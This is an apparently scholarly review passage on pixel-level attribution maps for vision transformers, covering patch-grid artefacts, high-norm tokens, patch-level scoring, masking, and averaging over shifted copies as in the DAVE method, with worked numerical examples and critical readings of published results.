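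*One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for a within-patch pattern. For each of many publicly available models, they summed the gradients over 1,000 varied images so that the content of individual images would largely cancel out. They repeated this with 1,000 images of random noise. In the ViT maps, the same pattern repeated across patches, with higher values at the centre of each patch than at its edges. Deng and Zhou attribute this to the shared patch embedding. Their explanation fits the formula, since the sum of Eᵀg over many images is Eᵀ times the sum of g.

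They interpret the maps as showing that ViTs are more sensitive to changes at patch centres. The maps don't fully support this if the sums keep the signs of the gradients. If a pixel has gradients of +5 and −5 for two images, the model is highly sensitive to it, but the gradients sum to zero. Averages of absolute values would show whether the interpretation is right.

In preliminary experiments, Deng and Zhou trained a ViT from scratch on ImageNet and found that the values at the patch centres gradually grew larger than those at the patch edges. Other training methods could produce different patterns. Cutting an image into patches makes a repeated pattern possible, but these results indicate that its shape and strength depend on training. Patches near the border of the image also had more influence than those in the middle, although the objects were often central. This difference must come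 from the token gradients, because all patches share the same matrix E.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares maps from a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, all fine-tuned on the same dataset. The maps show which pixels of a training image most influenced the prediction for a test image, so they explain a different quantity from a class score. After each map was averaged over 20 noisy copies, only the ViT maps consistently had a visible patchwise structure.

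The paper attributes this to gradients being computed independently within each patch, which it says limits the resolution to the patch size and often makes patches look uniform. That limit doesn't follow from the formula. The 768 filters can represent detail down to single pixels, and the token gradients are not independent, because attention connects all the patches. A patch would look uniform if its token gradient gave most weight to filters of nearly constant brightness. This could be common in the models tested, but that wouldn't make it a general rule.

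For the attribution methods in regular use, most of the evidence consists of pictures in the paper by Wróbel and colleagues. One figure compares their method, DAVE, with SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP, Chefer and colleagues' method and LeGrad on several ImageNet photographs. Wróbel and colleagues report patch-grid artefacts and more diffuse maps for several of the older methods. Further examples cover three ViTs trained with labels and one trained without. For the three trained with labels, they single out SmoothGrad for its grid artefacts, which fits the idea that removing speckle exposes a regular pattern. Chefer and colleagues' method and LeGrad score whole patches, so the blocks in their maps come from enlarging a coarse map instead.

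A second figure builds up DAVE step by step and comes closer to isolating the cause. It starts with input-times-gradient, then holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the gates in the nonlinear functions constant, which removes the part of the gradient that measures how these quantities change with the image. Wróbel and colleagues describe grid-like artefacts that remain after this step, as expected from the formula, because holding these quantities constant changes g but not Eᵀ. They name attention as another source of the artefacts, and its effect can't be separated from that of the patch embedding in this figure.

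The figure with the moved and rotated image is about phase dependence instead, because its shifts change the phase by 4 and 8 pixels on a 16-pixel grid.

These figures don't measure the grid, and how visible it looks depends on the colour scale and on how the brightest values are clipped. The paper's scores in the grid pointing game, such as 34.3% for SmoothGrad and 32.7% for input-times-gradient on ViT-B, don't capture patterns within a cell. Wróbel and colleagues call DAVE "artifact-free" in their conference slides, but supporting that claim would require something like a within-patch profile.

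*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, measures how stable maps are under noise, but not under shifts. It adds small random changes to the pixels and records the largest resulting change in each map, so lower values mean more stable maps.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 |
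| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | | 0.93 |

All four methods that apply to both networks were less stable on the ViT, and SmoothGrad was the most stable on both. This is consistent with its visible grid pattern, since a pattern that is the same in every noisy copy counts as perfectly stable in this test. Patch embedding alone can't explain the results, because Swin-B also uses patches that do not overlap, though smaller ones, and had a value of only 1.24 for the plain gradient. Nishankar and colleagues also noticed a fine texture aligned with the attention windows in Swin's gradient-based maps, but they did not measure it.

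### Patterns with other causes

Some regular or misplaced spots in ViT maps have causes other than the embedding matrix. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues traced artefacts in the features of DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, to a small number of tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) gives the threshold for these tokens as a norm above 150 in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers.

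These tokens appear where a patch closely resembles its four neighbours, as in a clear sky. They contain less information than ordinary tokens about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. The model seems to reuse patches with little content of their own to store this global information. The proposed remedy is to retrain the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that can store it instead.

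Later work questions how widely this explanation applies. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies particular neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activity in a trained model, which imitates registers without retraining. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), a model trained only on whole-image labels tends to encode the image's meaning in background patches, a shortcut the paper calls lazy aggregation. Restricting the connections between distant patches reduced the artefacts.

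*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) adds that some tokens attract a lot of attention, and so appear as bright spots in an attention map, without having a large norm. Identifying high-norm tokens therefore requires checking the norms themselves. An attribution method based on attention weights may highlight the patches of such high-attention tokens even if the tokens look normal.

High-norm tokens affect whole patches, and their locations depend on the image. In a pixel-level map, such a token might appear as an unusually strong patch in an empty area, but it would not produce the same ramp or central peak inside every patch. Registers could change the token gradients, and retraining with them could change E, but the same Eᵀ would still map the token gradients to pixels in every patch.

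Positional encodings are a third source of the grid pattern. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang et al., 2024) attributes grid-like artefacts in ViT features to the positional encodings added at the input. Because these encodings depend on position rather than image content, the artefacts should recur at the same places in different images. Ercan treats the patch grid itself as a source of aliasing and classes this kind of feature denoising as related work, not as a direct competitor to methods that vary the patch phase.

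A shift by exactly one patch, the control in the phase sweep, also helps to tell the three causes apart.

| Cause | Typical appearance | After a shift by one whole patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared embedding matrix | Same profile inside every patch, jumps at borders | Aligned maps have the profile in the same place |
| High-norm tokens | A few whole patches, mostly in uniform areas | The spots probably move with the content |
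| Positional encodings | Same places in the frame across images | The pattern stays in the frame, so aligned maps differ |

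## Patch-level maps, upsampling and masking

A common way to avoid the grid patterns of pixel-level maps is to give each patch a single score. The method stops at the tokens without multiplying by Eᵀ, so the embedding matrix cannot leave a pattern inside the patches. For ViT-B/16, this gives a 14 by 14 map, which software enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels.

### Scoring the patches

Attention rollout comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), a paper on language models. The method averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads and adds the identity matrix, because each layer adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers together. The class token's row of the product contains one score per patch.

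Take a class token, two patches and two layers. In the last layer, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2, so its row becomes (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) with the identity added. Suppose that the corresponding rows of the layer before are (1.2, 0.4, 0.4) for the class token, (0, 1.5, 0.5) for patch 1 and (0, 0.5, 1.5) for patch 2. The class token's row in the product is

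1.2 × (1.2, 0.4, 0.4) + 0.6 × (0, 1.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (0, 0.5, 1.5) = (1.44, 1.48, 1.08).

Patch 1 got three times as much attention as patch 2 in the last layer, but its rollout score was only 37% higher, because the earlier layer had already mixed the two patches.

Rollout never uses the class score, so its map is the same for "cat" and "dog". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the map depend on the class by replacing each layer's matrix with

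I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, R is the relevance that LRP assigns to those weights, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The rest works as in rollout. The method arranges the class token's row as a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. It is called Transformer Attribution in later comparisons.

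Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, avoid multiplying the layers together. For each layer, LeGrad averages the tokens, applies the classifier to the average and differentiates the resulting score s with respect to that layer's attention weights. With h heads and n patches, token j receives

(1/(h(n + 1))) Σ (∂s/∂A[i, j])⁺,

where the sum covers all heads and all attending tokens i. LeGrad drops the class token's value, averages the patch values over the layers, enlarges the grid and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

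On images with outlined objects, LeGrad's maps for a ViT-B/16 trained on captioned images had a mean intersection over union of 58.7%, compared with 40.6% for rollout and 47.5% for a later, simplified version of Chefer and colleagues' method. LeGrad's lead was much smaller in deletion tests on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, where it beat the original Transformer Attribution by 0.5 and 1.8 points for the predicted class. The localisation result deserves less weight because a fixed spot at the centre of the image can also score well on such measures.

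Other methods refine the scores further. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), for example, also accounts for how much each layer changes a token's length and direction, but it still produces one number per patch.

### What interpolation adds

Along one axis, the centre of patch j lies at column 16j + 7.5, counting from zero. Between the centres of patches j and j + 1, linear interpolation sets column n of the map to

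M[n] = (1 − t)s_j + t s_{j+1}, with t = (n − 16j − 7.5)/16.

Bilinear interpolation interpolates linearly along both axes, so each of the 50,176 pixels is a weighted average of at most four patch scores. The enlarged map looks detailed but contains no more information than the 196 scores. Away from the image border, its brightest pixels lie next to a patch centre, regardless of which part of the patch the model used.

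Interpolation also makes the grid harder to detect. If the patch scores have the same average everywhere, averaging the enlarged maps of many images gives a flat profile inside the patches. The variance may still reveal the grid. If neighbouring scores vary independently, the variance halfway between two patch centres is half the variance at the centres.

### A lesion smaller than a patch

Suppose a chest scan contains a lesion 4 pixels wide, and each patch's score equals the fraction of the lesion inside that patch. The table shows the lesion moving right, from a patch that covers columns 96 to 111 into the next one.

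| Lesion's columns | Score of left patch | Score of right patch | Centre of lesion | Peak of enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96–99 | 1 | 0 | 97.5 | 103.5 |
| 108–111 | 1 | 0 | 109.5 | 103.5 |
| 109–112 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 110.5 | 103.5 |
| 110–113 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 111.5 | Flat from 103.5 to 119.5 |
| 111–114 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 112.5 | 119.5 |
| 112–115 | 0 | 1 | 113.5 | 119.5 |

The map stays still for the first 12 pixels of the lesion's movement. The peak then jumps 16 pixels when the lesion moves two pixels, from columns 109–112 to 111–114. If the scan shows a chest 35 cm wide, the lesion measures about 6 mm and the jump about 2.5 cm, which could move the peak from lung to rib.

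A map that stays still when the image shifts also fails equivariance. After a 12-pixel shift, inverse alignment moves the unchanged map back by 12 pixels, so its peak no longer matches the original peak.

In a real ViT, the patch score can also change when the lesion moves within a single patch, because different weights then multiply the lesion's pixels. Rescaling may hide this change. If a patch scores 3, 5 and 7 at successive lesion positions and every other patch scores zero, LeGrad's final step rescales each map to a peak of 1, so all three maps become identical.

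Patch-level maps are therefore a reasonable choice for objects that cover many patches, where an error of half a patch matters little and a strong pixel pattern would distract the reader. They are unsuitable for determining which of two structures inside one patch the model used. They remain phase-dependent for objects of any size, because the attention weights and gradients used to compute the scores depend on each token's content.

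### Masks that cut across tokens

A black square of 16 by 16 pixels aligned with the patch grid covers all 256 pixels of one patch. Moving it 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down makes it cover 64 pixels in each of four patches. The masked area is the same, but one token loses all its content in the first case and four tokens each lose a quarter in the second. Of the 256 possible offsets, one affects a single token, 30 affect two and 225 affect four.

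When the image moves by 8 pixels, a mask that moves with the content covers the same tissue but cuts through the tokens differently, while a mask that stays on the grid still covers whole tokens but different tissue. The mask can cover both the same tissue and whole tokens only when the image moves by a whole number of patches.

RISE, a masking method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, averages over these alignments. It draws small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them by bilinear interpolation to slightly more than the image size, and crops each at a random offset of up to one cell. It then multiplies the image by each mask Mᵢ, runs the model and gives pixel λ the score

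S(λ) = (1/(N · E[M])) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of masks and E[M] the average mask value. Roughly, this is the average class score over the runs in which the pixel was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the random offsets to make masking more flexible, years before ViTs.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells as a control for methods that need access to the model's internals. On a 224-pixel image each cell is 28 pixels wide. Since 28 is not a multiple of the 16-pixel patch width, the cell borders in a single mask fall at four different positions relative to the patch grid, and the random offsets produce the remaining positions.

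But only the masks move. The content stays at the same patch phase in all 4,000 runs, so any dependence of the model itself on the phase remains. An example is the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and the sum of squared tokens as the score. If random masks independently hide each bright pixel half the time, the average score is 16.5 when the left pixel is visible and 9 when the right one is. After a shift of one pixel to the right, the averages are 5 and 6.5, so the order reverses. As with the gradient maps, the reversal reflects how this small model behaves.

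### Deleting whole tokens

A blacked-out patch keeps its token, which still carries a positional encoding and takes part in attention. The black square may also mislead the model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 patches in images given to a ResNet-50 and found that its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze and crossword puzzle. Once they had removed a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do with its content. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first.

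Patches can be removed more cleanly from a ViT, because attention accepts any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the removed patches' tokens from a small ViT, which often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. The comparison with the ResNet changes both the architecture and how patches are removed, so token deletion may not explain the whole difference. Training the ResNet with half the patches missing reduced its bias, while the same training hardly changed the ViT.

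They also tested LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off, using eight different colours to fill the regions switched off. For the ResNet, explanations made with different colours agreed only slightly more than random explanations did. Token deletion needs no fill colour, so the explanations agree by construction.

*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) presents an attribution method that deletes tokens after the model has added the positional encodings, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. The method derives its masks from the model's activations rather than choosing them at random. In ViT-Base, each of the 12 layers represents a patch with 768 numbers, which gives 9,216 activation maps over the 196 patches. The method groups these maps into 1,024 clusters and turns each cluster's average map into a mask that keeps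 the 98 patches with the highest values. Halving the number of patches cuts the comparisons in attention to about a quarter. A patch's score is the average class score over the runs that include it, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the resulting map.

Englebert and colleagues report better results than earlier transformer methods on several measures, including insertion, deletion and the pointing game. For the pointing game, they excluded 2,892 of 5,000 images because the bounding box covered more than half the frame.

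Token deletion removes only whole patches, so its masks never cut across tokens, but the grid still determines how objects are divided. If a lesion straddles two patches and either half is enough for the diagnosis, deleting one token at a time barely lowers the score, and both patches seem unimportant. If the image is shifted so that the lesion falls inside one patch, deleting that patch removes all the evidence.

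### Activation patching

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) respond to this redundancy problem in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* by testing whether a patch's tokens are enough to support the class. Their method, CAAP, runs the model once on the picture and once on a white image. For each patch, it copies the picture's activations for the 3 by 3 block of tokens around that patch into the white image's computation, over the first two thirds of the layers. It then recomputes the class token and uses the resulting class score as the patch's attribution. CAAP gives every patch its own class token, so it can compute all the scores in parallel.

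The table compares it with other methods on ImageNet. Each figure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points, and larger is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. CLIP learns from captioned images.

| Model | Attention rollout | Transformer Attribution | RISE | Best other method | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −4.9 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
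| ViT-L/16 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 22.8 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.8 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | −5.5 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 35.8 | 33.3 |

CAAP leads on four of the five models. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, RISE does better than CAAP with a ViT-B/16 (23.1 to 20.3). The comparison does not include LeGrad.

A simpler version, which pastes the 3 by 3 block of pixels into a white image, helps to show what patching the activations contributes. Its average insertion score minus its average deletion score is 13.9 for ViT-L/16, 31.5 for CLIP, 29.6 for DINOv2 and 31.2 for DeiT3. The differences Izadi and colleagues list for this version are smaller and don't match their own averages. CAAP still does better on all four models, but only by about two points on DeiT3.

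CAAP's scores are also harder to tie to a place in the image, because the copied activations have passed through many attention layers and may contain information from elsewhere. A high score shows that the tokens contain evidence for the class, but that evidence may not have come from the pixels beneath them. Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the layers to limit this mixing. High-norm tokens, which store information about the whole image in empty patches, would be a particular problem. CAAP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 41% of images for DINOv2-L, where such tokens are known to occur, compared with 73 to 83% for the other three large models. Most other methods also scored lower on DINOv2-L than on CLIP-L, so this is only weak evidence that high-norm tokens are the cause. The paper gives a sample of 500 images, but the margins of error for this measure match a sample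 of about 128.

For ViT-B/16, a 3 by 3 block of patches covers 48 by 48 pixels, so the scores of neighbouring patches depend on overlapping regions. Single tokens gave worse results. The block therefore makes CAAP more faithful on these tests, but reduces its resolution below that of the patch grid. Izadi and colleagues did not test how CAAP's maps respond to shifts.

### Learned upsampling

FeatUp (2024) is designed to recover the lost resolution. It runs a network on slightly altered copies of an image and searches for a single high-resolution feature map. When this map is altered in the same way as any copy and then shrunk, it should match the network's coarse features for that copy. One version fits a small network to each image. Another trains a general upsampler that uses the full-resolution image as a guide. Later upsamplers such as LoftUp and JAFAR (both 2025) also use the full-resolution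 image as a guide.

Shifted copies contain information that a single copy lacks. For the signal with two bright pixels, the tokens from all four phases together make up the complete stride-1 output. In the deeper layers of a ViT, however, features from different copies may be inconsistent because the model has processed the copies differently. A single feature map fitted to all of them is then a compromise and may not describe the model's computation on the original image.

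The guide picture is a bigger problem for attribution. Suppose a patch with a score of 1 contains both a lesion and the edge of a rib. An upsampler that receives only the patch scores and the picture must produce the same fine detail whether the model used the lesion or the rib. If the rib has the sharper edge, the enlarged map may well follow the rib.

Two controls can separate detail that reflects the model's evidence from detail that comes from edges in the image. The first replaces the patch scores with random numbers and upsamples them using the same image as a guide. Any fine outlines that remain come from the image. The second masks the part of a patch that the upsampled map highlights and, separately, an equally large part that it does not, then compares how far the class score falls.

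## Averaging explanations over shifted copies of the image

Shifting an image moves its content relative to the patch borders. One can therefore compute a pixel-level map for each of several shifted copies, shift the maps back into alignment and average them. This requires no retraining or guide image, but it takes at least one run of the model per copy, and the averaged map explains a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

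### The model behind an averaged map

For a row of pixels with cyclic edges, let T_r be a shift by r pixels. Running the network at all P phases and averaging the scores gives a new model,

f̄(x) = (1/P) Σ f(T_r x), with r from 0 to P − 1.

By the chain rule, each term has the gradient T_rᵀ∇f(T_r x). Since T_rᵀ undoes the shift, the right-hand side of

∇f̄(x) = (1/P) Σ T_rᵀ∇f(T_r x)

is the mean of the inverse-aligned gradient maps. This mean is therefore exactly the gradient map of the phase-averaged model. For an image the sum covers P² phases, or 256 for 16-pixel patches.

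The table completes the example of the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and the sum of squared tokens as the score.

| Shift | Tokens | Score | Gradient map after inverse alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1 | 17 | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 1 | 0, 3 | 9 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 25 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 7 | 49 | 0, 14, 28, 42, 56, 0, 0, 0 |
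| Average | | 25 | 2, 7.5, 15.5, 25, 25, 15.5, 7.5, 2 |

The averaged map is symmetric and highest on the two bright pixels. Averaging removes the ramp inside each patch and the jump at the patch border. The map is exactly a quarter of the stride-1 map, because the four phases together contain every stride-1 output once. Averaging does not turn a real ViT into a network with a stride of one pixel, because attention never compares tokens from different phases.

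A plain ViT without positional encoding gives the same score after a cyclic shift by a whole patch. Its phase-averaged score is therefore invariant to every cyclic shift, and the averaged gradient map moves exactly with the image. With positional encodings, a one-pixel shift replaces one term of the average:

f̄(T₁x) − f̄(x) = [f(T_P x) − f(x)]/P.

For 16-pixel patches, the averaged score thus changes by a sixteenth of the amount that the ordinary score changes after a whole-patch shift. The same fraction applies to the aligned gradient maps, so the 16-pixel control in a phase sweep can indicate how consistent the fully averaged maps will be.

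Input-times-gradient has the same averaging property, and so does Integrated Gradients with a single-colour baseline. The property fails if a method rescales each map before averaging, as LeGrad does. In the example, the map from the phase that scores 9 would then count as much as the map from the phase that scores 49.

Shifts that push pixels out of the frame bias the average near the edges. Suppose the copies move right by 0 to 15 pixels and zeros fill the gap. A pixel in the last column then appears in only one of the 16 copies, so its average is low however the model uses it. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of copies that contain it corrects this, but the result is no longer the exact gradient of the score averaged over the copies.

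### What the average hides

At the original position, the small model in the example relies mainly on the left bright pixel, but the averaged map gives both bright pixels the same value. Equal values are correct for the phase-averaged model, whose score falls from 25 to 7.5 when either pixel is removed, but wrong for the network run only at the original position.

The same could happen with the re-cropped chest scan. If the classifier relied on the lung at half the phases and on the rib at the other half, the averaged map would show two spots of moderate strength in every crop. The map would look stable, although the classifier never relied on both spots at once.

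One solution is to average the predictions over the same phases, so that the map and the prediction come from the same model, but this makes every prediction take more computation. A safeguard that takes less computation is to report how much each pixel's score varies between phases. In the example, the right bright pixel's score averages 25 but ranges from 2 to 56, a variation that the mean alone does not show.

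Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer explanation methods that are robust by design to methods made robust by averaging. But if a ViT's score depends on the phase, either kind would hide that dependence.

### Combining coarse maps

Before ViTs became standard, *Augmented Grad-CAM* (Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, 2020) used transformed copies of the image to seek finer Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. Some transformers also produce coarse maps. Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, whose last layers have only 7 by 7 positions. Enlarging such a map 32 times in each direction turns each position into a block 32 pixels wide. Swin's shifted windows cannot be the general cause of the blocks, because PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S don't have them.

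Morbidelli and colleagues computed 100 maps per image, one from the original and 99 from copies rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels. They then searched for a single detailed map h that could account for all the coarse maps g_l, by minimising

½ Σ ‖D A_l h − g_l‖² + λ TV(h) + (μ/2)‖h‖².

Here A_l applies the l-th transformation and D shrinks the result to the size of a coarse map. TV sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle but permits sharp edges. The last term keeps the solution stable.

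The maps were tested on ImageNet images by drawing a box around the largest region above 15% of the peak and measuring the box's error against the annotated object.

| Map | Localisation error, top prediction |
|---|---|
| Single Grad-CAM | 59.08% |
| Average of aligned maps | 59.64% |
| Maximum of aligned maps | 58.17% |
| Optimised detailed map | 57.25% |

Plain averaging did slightly worse than a single map. A likely reason is that averaging spreads the map out, so a threshold at 15% of the peak produces too large a box. The optimisation recovers detail from the differences between the copies, which averaging removes.

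The optimisation assumes that one detailed map underlies all the coarse ones. But Morbidelli and colleagues also point out that the network is not perfectly invariant to rotation and translation, so its maps for the copies are not just rotated or shifted versions of its map for the original image. As with FeatUp, the result is a compromise between maps that may reflect different computations.

### DAVE

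DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies averaging to pixel-level maps for ViTs. Before averaging, it splits the gradient into two parts and discards one.

The split relies on writing each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to its input X, plus a constant:

F(X) = L(X)X + B.

The derivative has two terms. The first is L(X), which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation. The second, the operator variation, accounts for how L(X) changes with X. DAVE keeps only the effective transformation.

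GELU, the usual nonlinear function in a ViT's MLP, is a simple case. It computes xφ(x), where φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its derivative is φ(x) + xφ′(x). At x = −1, the two terms are 0.159 and −0.242, so the full derivative is −0.083, while DAVE uses only the first term, 0.159.

In an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights and the matrices that compute the values and the output. In layer normalisation, it contains the division by each token's standard deviation. DAVE computes all these quantities for the given image and holds them fixed. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one large matrix W(x), and W(x)x equals the class score minus the contributions of the constants.

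Squaring a token t multiplies it by itself, so the effective transformation is t and the operator variation is also t. Dropping the operator variation halves every gradient in the one-dimensional example. The first map becomes (4, 8, 12, 16, 1, 2, 3, 4), which still has the ramp and the jump, so the split does not remove the grid pattern in this example.

Discarding operator variation can also remove real evidence. Suppose the score is ab, where the value a determines how much attention the model gives to b. With a = b = 1, setting either to zero removes the whole score, and the gradient is (1, 1). If a is treated as a constant attention weight, the map becomes (0, 1), and a receives no credit. Wróbel and colleagues expect the later averaging to restore the stable part of such dependence on the input, but in this example a would receive zero in every copy. Their conference slides compare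 DAVE with and without operator variation on pictures of a panda, a butterfly and an airliner, but pictures alone can't establish whether the discarded part was noise or evidence.

### DAVE's averaging steps

The second stage of DAVE computes the effective transformation for altered copies of the image, reverses each alteration in the result, and averages the results. It is modelled on the Reynolds operator, which averages over a complete group of transformations, such as all cyclic shifts, and keeps exactly the equivariant part. DAVE averages only over transformations that keep the image close to the original. Wróbel and colleagues prove that their version preserves any part that is already equivariant and never increases the overall size of the map, provided the transformations preserve lengths. The guarantee about size is weak, because it would still hold if averaging didn't reduce an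 unwanted component at all.

The experiments used horizontal flips half the time, rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction, and wrapped shifts of up to a tenth of the image along each axis. A tenth of 224 pixels is about 22, more than the width of a patch, so the shifts cover every phase. The flips do not meet the theory's condition that transformed images be close to the original, because mirroring an image is not a small change.

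The third stage adds Gaussian noise to each copy to suppress detail that changes rapidly with the input. The complete procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a random transformation and random noise, and apply both to the image.
2. Run the model on this copy. Each layer receives its input twice, once as ordinary data and once as a copy that blocks gradients. The blocked copy determines the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates. Both copies hold the same values, so the class score is unaffected.
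3. Propagate the class score back to the pixels. Because the second input blocks gradients, the result is the effective transformation.
4. Undo the spatial transformation and add the result to a running total.
5. After 50 copies, divide the total by 50 and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the original image.

The second step, the conditioned forward pass, is DAVE's Algorithm 1, and the whole loop is Algorithm 2. Each copy requires a forward and a backward pass, so DAVE with 50 copies takes about as much compute as SmoothGrad with 50 noisy images.

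If the shifts cover every phase equally and there is no noise, flipping or rotation, the entries of the final map add up to the phase-averaged score, apart from the contributions of the constants. Slides from a talk on DAVE list those contributions as an unsolved problem. In the example, each bright pixel receives 12.5 and the total is 25. With noise, the total generally differs from the phase-averaged score because the last step uses the clean image.

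The noise for standard ViTs is stronger than "small Gaussian perturbation", the phrase in the main text of the paper, suggests. For each copy, the appendix draws a number t between 0 and 0.5 and replaces the image by

x_t = (1 − t)x + √(1 − (1 − t)²) ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.5, this halves the contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. For images normalised to a standard deviation of about 1, the noise is then stronger than the picture. DAVE's map therefore partly describes how the model handles heavily corrupted images, which may differ from how it handles the clean one.

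### Which patterns DAVE can remove

According to the talk, the averaging assumes that the grid pattern stays in place while the useful attribution moves with the image, and that the remaining noise varies much faster across the map than the attribution does.

The first assumption is only partly true of a ViT. A within-patch pattern stays fixed to the grid, but the token gradients change with the phase, as the four maps in the example do. Averaging reduces both effects. It cancels the fixed pattern, because that pattern falls at different offsets in the aligned copies, and it replaces the phase-dependent part with a mean.

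Averaging over fifty random copies leaves about 1/√50, or a seventh, of a pattern's variation if the copies' phases are independent and equally likely. Rotation also helps reduce the pattern because it changes the patch phase in most of the image. At 100 pixels from the centre, for example, a rotation of 10 degrees moves the content by 17 pixels.

Averaging over DAVE's shifts of up to 22 pixels suppresses patterns that repeat with the patch grid, but it has little effect on a broad bias towards one part of the frame, such as positional encodings might cause. If whole-pixel offsets from −22 to 22 are equally likely, averaging over all of them reduces a wave 16 pixels long, the width of a patch, to about 6% of its amplitude. A wave as long as the image, 224 pixels, keeps 93%.

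DAVE also multiplies the averaged transformation by the original image, so some of the fine detail in its maps may come from the pixels themselves. Even a completely uniform transformation would produce a scaled copy of the picture, with all its outlines. Wróbel and colleagues show that three ViTs sometimes give different maps for the same photograph, which suggests that the maps do depend on the model. Substituting the transformation from an untrained network would be a stronger test.

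### Localisation and deletion results

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four models of the same size, all with 16-pixel patches. DINO was pretrained without labels, so they trained a linear classifier on its frozen class token. The table compares DAVE with the best of six other methods on each model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Grid pointing game, DAVE | Best other method | Energy pointing game, DAVE | Best other method |
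|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.19 | 58.40 (AttnLRP) | 78.60 | 80.82 (Chefer) |
| DeiT-B | 63.52 | 55.47 (Chefer) | 82.23 | 79.62 (Chefer) |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.76 | 53.84 (AttnLRP) | 82.43 | 81.94 (Chefer) |
| DINO-B | 51.33 | 49.99 (Chefer) | 83.38 | 82.26 (LeGrad) |

DAVE had the highest score in seven of the eight comparisons, but scored below Chefer and colleagues' method in the energy pointing game on ViT-B. According to the appendix, the grid pointing game score is the usual share of positive attribution, although the main text describes it differently.

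The clearest gains are in the grid pointing game on the two DeiT models, at 8 and 12 points, compared with less than 2 points on ViT-B and DINO-B. The test used 500 grids. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across grids, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the smaller gains may not be reliable. In the energy pointing game, DAVE beat patch-level methods by less than 3 points, a modest gain for a map with 256 times as many positions.

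Neither measure tests whether the maps are consistent under shifts or free of grid patterns. Rotating DAVE's maps back and averaging them also smooths them. Smoothing alone can raise localisation scores, so it may account for some of DAVE's lead. AttnLRP was not averaged over the same 50 transformed copies, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of averaging from that of the effective transformation.

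In the deletion test, which removes the least important pixels first, DAVE had the flattest curves on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B. This result is better evidence of faithfulness than the localisation scores, because the test measures the model's response on the original grid. However, the test sets deleted pixels to zero, which may favour DAVE over methods that don't multiply by the pixel values. DAVE usually gives a pixel with a value near zero a score near zero, and deleting that pixel barely changes the image.

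### How much consistency is built in

The main figure offered as evidence of DAVE's consistency uses a rotation of 5 degrees and shifts of 20 and 8 pixels, all within the range over which DAVE averages. The two maps in the figure are therefore averages over overlapping sets of images.

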